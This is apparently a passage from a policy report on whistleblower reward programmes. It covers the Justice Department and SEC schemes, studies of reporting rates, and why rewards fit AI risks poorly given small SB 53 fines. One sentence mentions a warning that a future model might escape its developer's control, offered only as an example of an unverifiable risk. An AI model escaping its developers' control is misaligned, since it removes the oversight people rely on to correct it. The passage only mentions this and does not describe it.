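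A programme's design can still encourage people to bypass their employer. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, points out that a Justice Department scheme begun in 2024 pays only for information the government does not already have. Companies can earn lenient treatment by reporting themselves quickly, so employees might fear that if they tell a manager first, the company will report before they do and they will lose the reward. The scheme reduces this risk by keeping employees eligible if they go to the department within 120 days of reporting internally.

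Rewards need not cost taxpayers much, since they usually come from money that wrongdoers pay. But they depend on an agency that is willing to bring cases. Debevoise reports that the SEC awarded only $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, a steep fall that may reflect closer scrutiny of claims. As of March 2026, the agency had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership. A would-be whistleblower must weigh a definite risk to their career against a payment that may depend on who runs the agency several years later.

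Another concern is that payment weakens people's sense of moral duty, but experiments on this have given conflicting results, according to Beri and Baker. The case for rewards is still strong for fraud, because the studies of real cases found more reports and no loss of quality.

### What the studies leave out

These studies measure how often people report misconduct, how regulators enforce existing law and how companies behave afterwards. None of them measures whether a disclosure led to a new law. Call and colleagues, for example, included only cases in which the authorities had taken action, so their data would omit someone whose disclosure led to a new law but no penalty.

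This is partly because researchers can compare hundreds of fraud cases, but few disclosures become prominent enough to influence a national law, and each law has many causes. A fair test would include disclosures that failed and similar problems that no insider revealed. Dyck and colleagues mention one apparent success, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in response to a series of corporate frauds. They note that Congress acted too quickly for anyone to check the assumptions behind the law, so a law prompted by a disclosure may still be poorly designed.

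The other difficulty is that many AI risks, unlike fraud, have no legal definition. Investigators can compare a company's accounts with its actual finances and decide whether someone lied. They have no similar way to check a warning that a future model might escape its developer's control, because nothing has happened yet that could prove it right or wrong.

The sample of 30 famous cases comes closer to this situation, because a fifth of them concerned safety. In one, David Lochridge warned in 2018 that OceanGate's experimental *Titan* submersible was unsafe. The company fired him, and in 2023 the vessel imploded, killing all five people on board. Few outsiders could have judged his warning when he made it, but engineers could at least have tested the hull. The sample has too few such cases to show how regulators usually treat a warning about an accident that has not happened.

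The legal gap also limits the effect of rewards. A whistleblower who is paid a share of the penalty gets nothing if no law was broken, and little if the penalty is small. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If California paid a whistleblower 30 per cent of that, the reward would be $300,000, little more than half of what a typical Anthropic engineer reportedly makes in a year.
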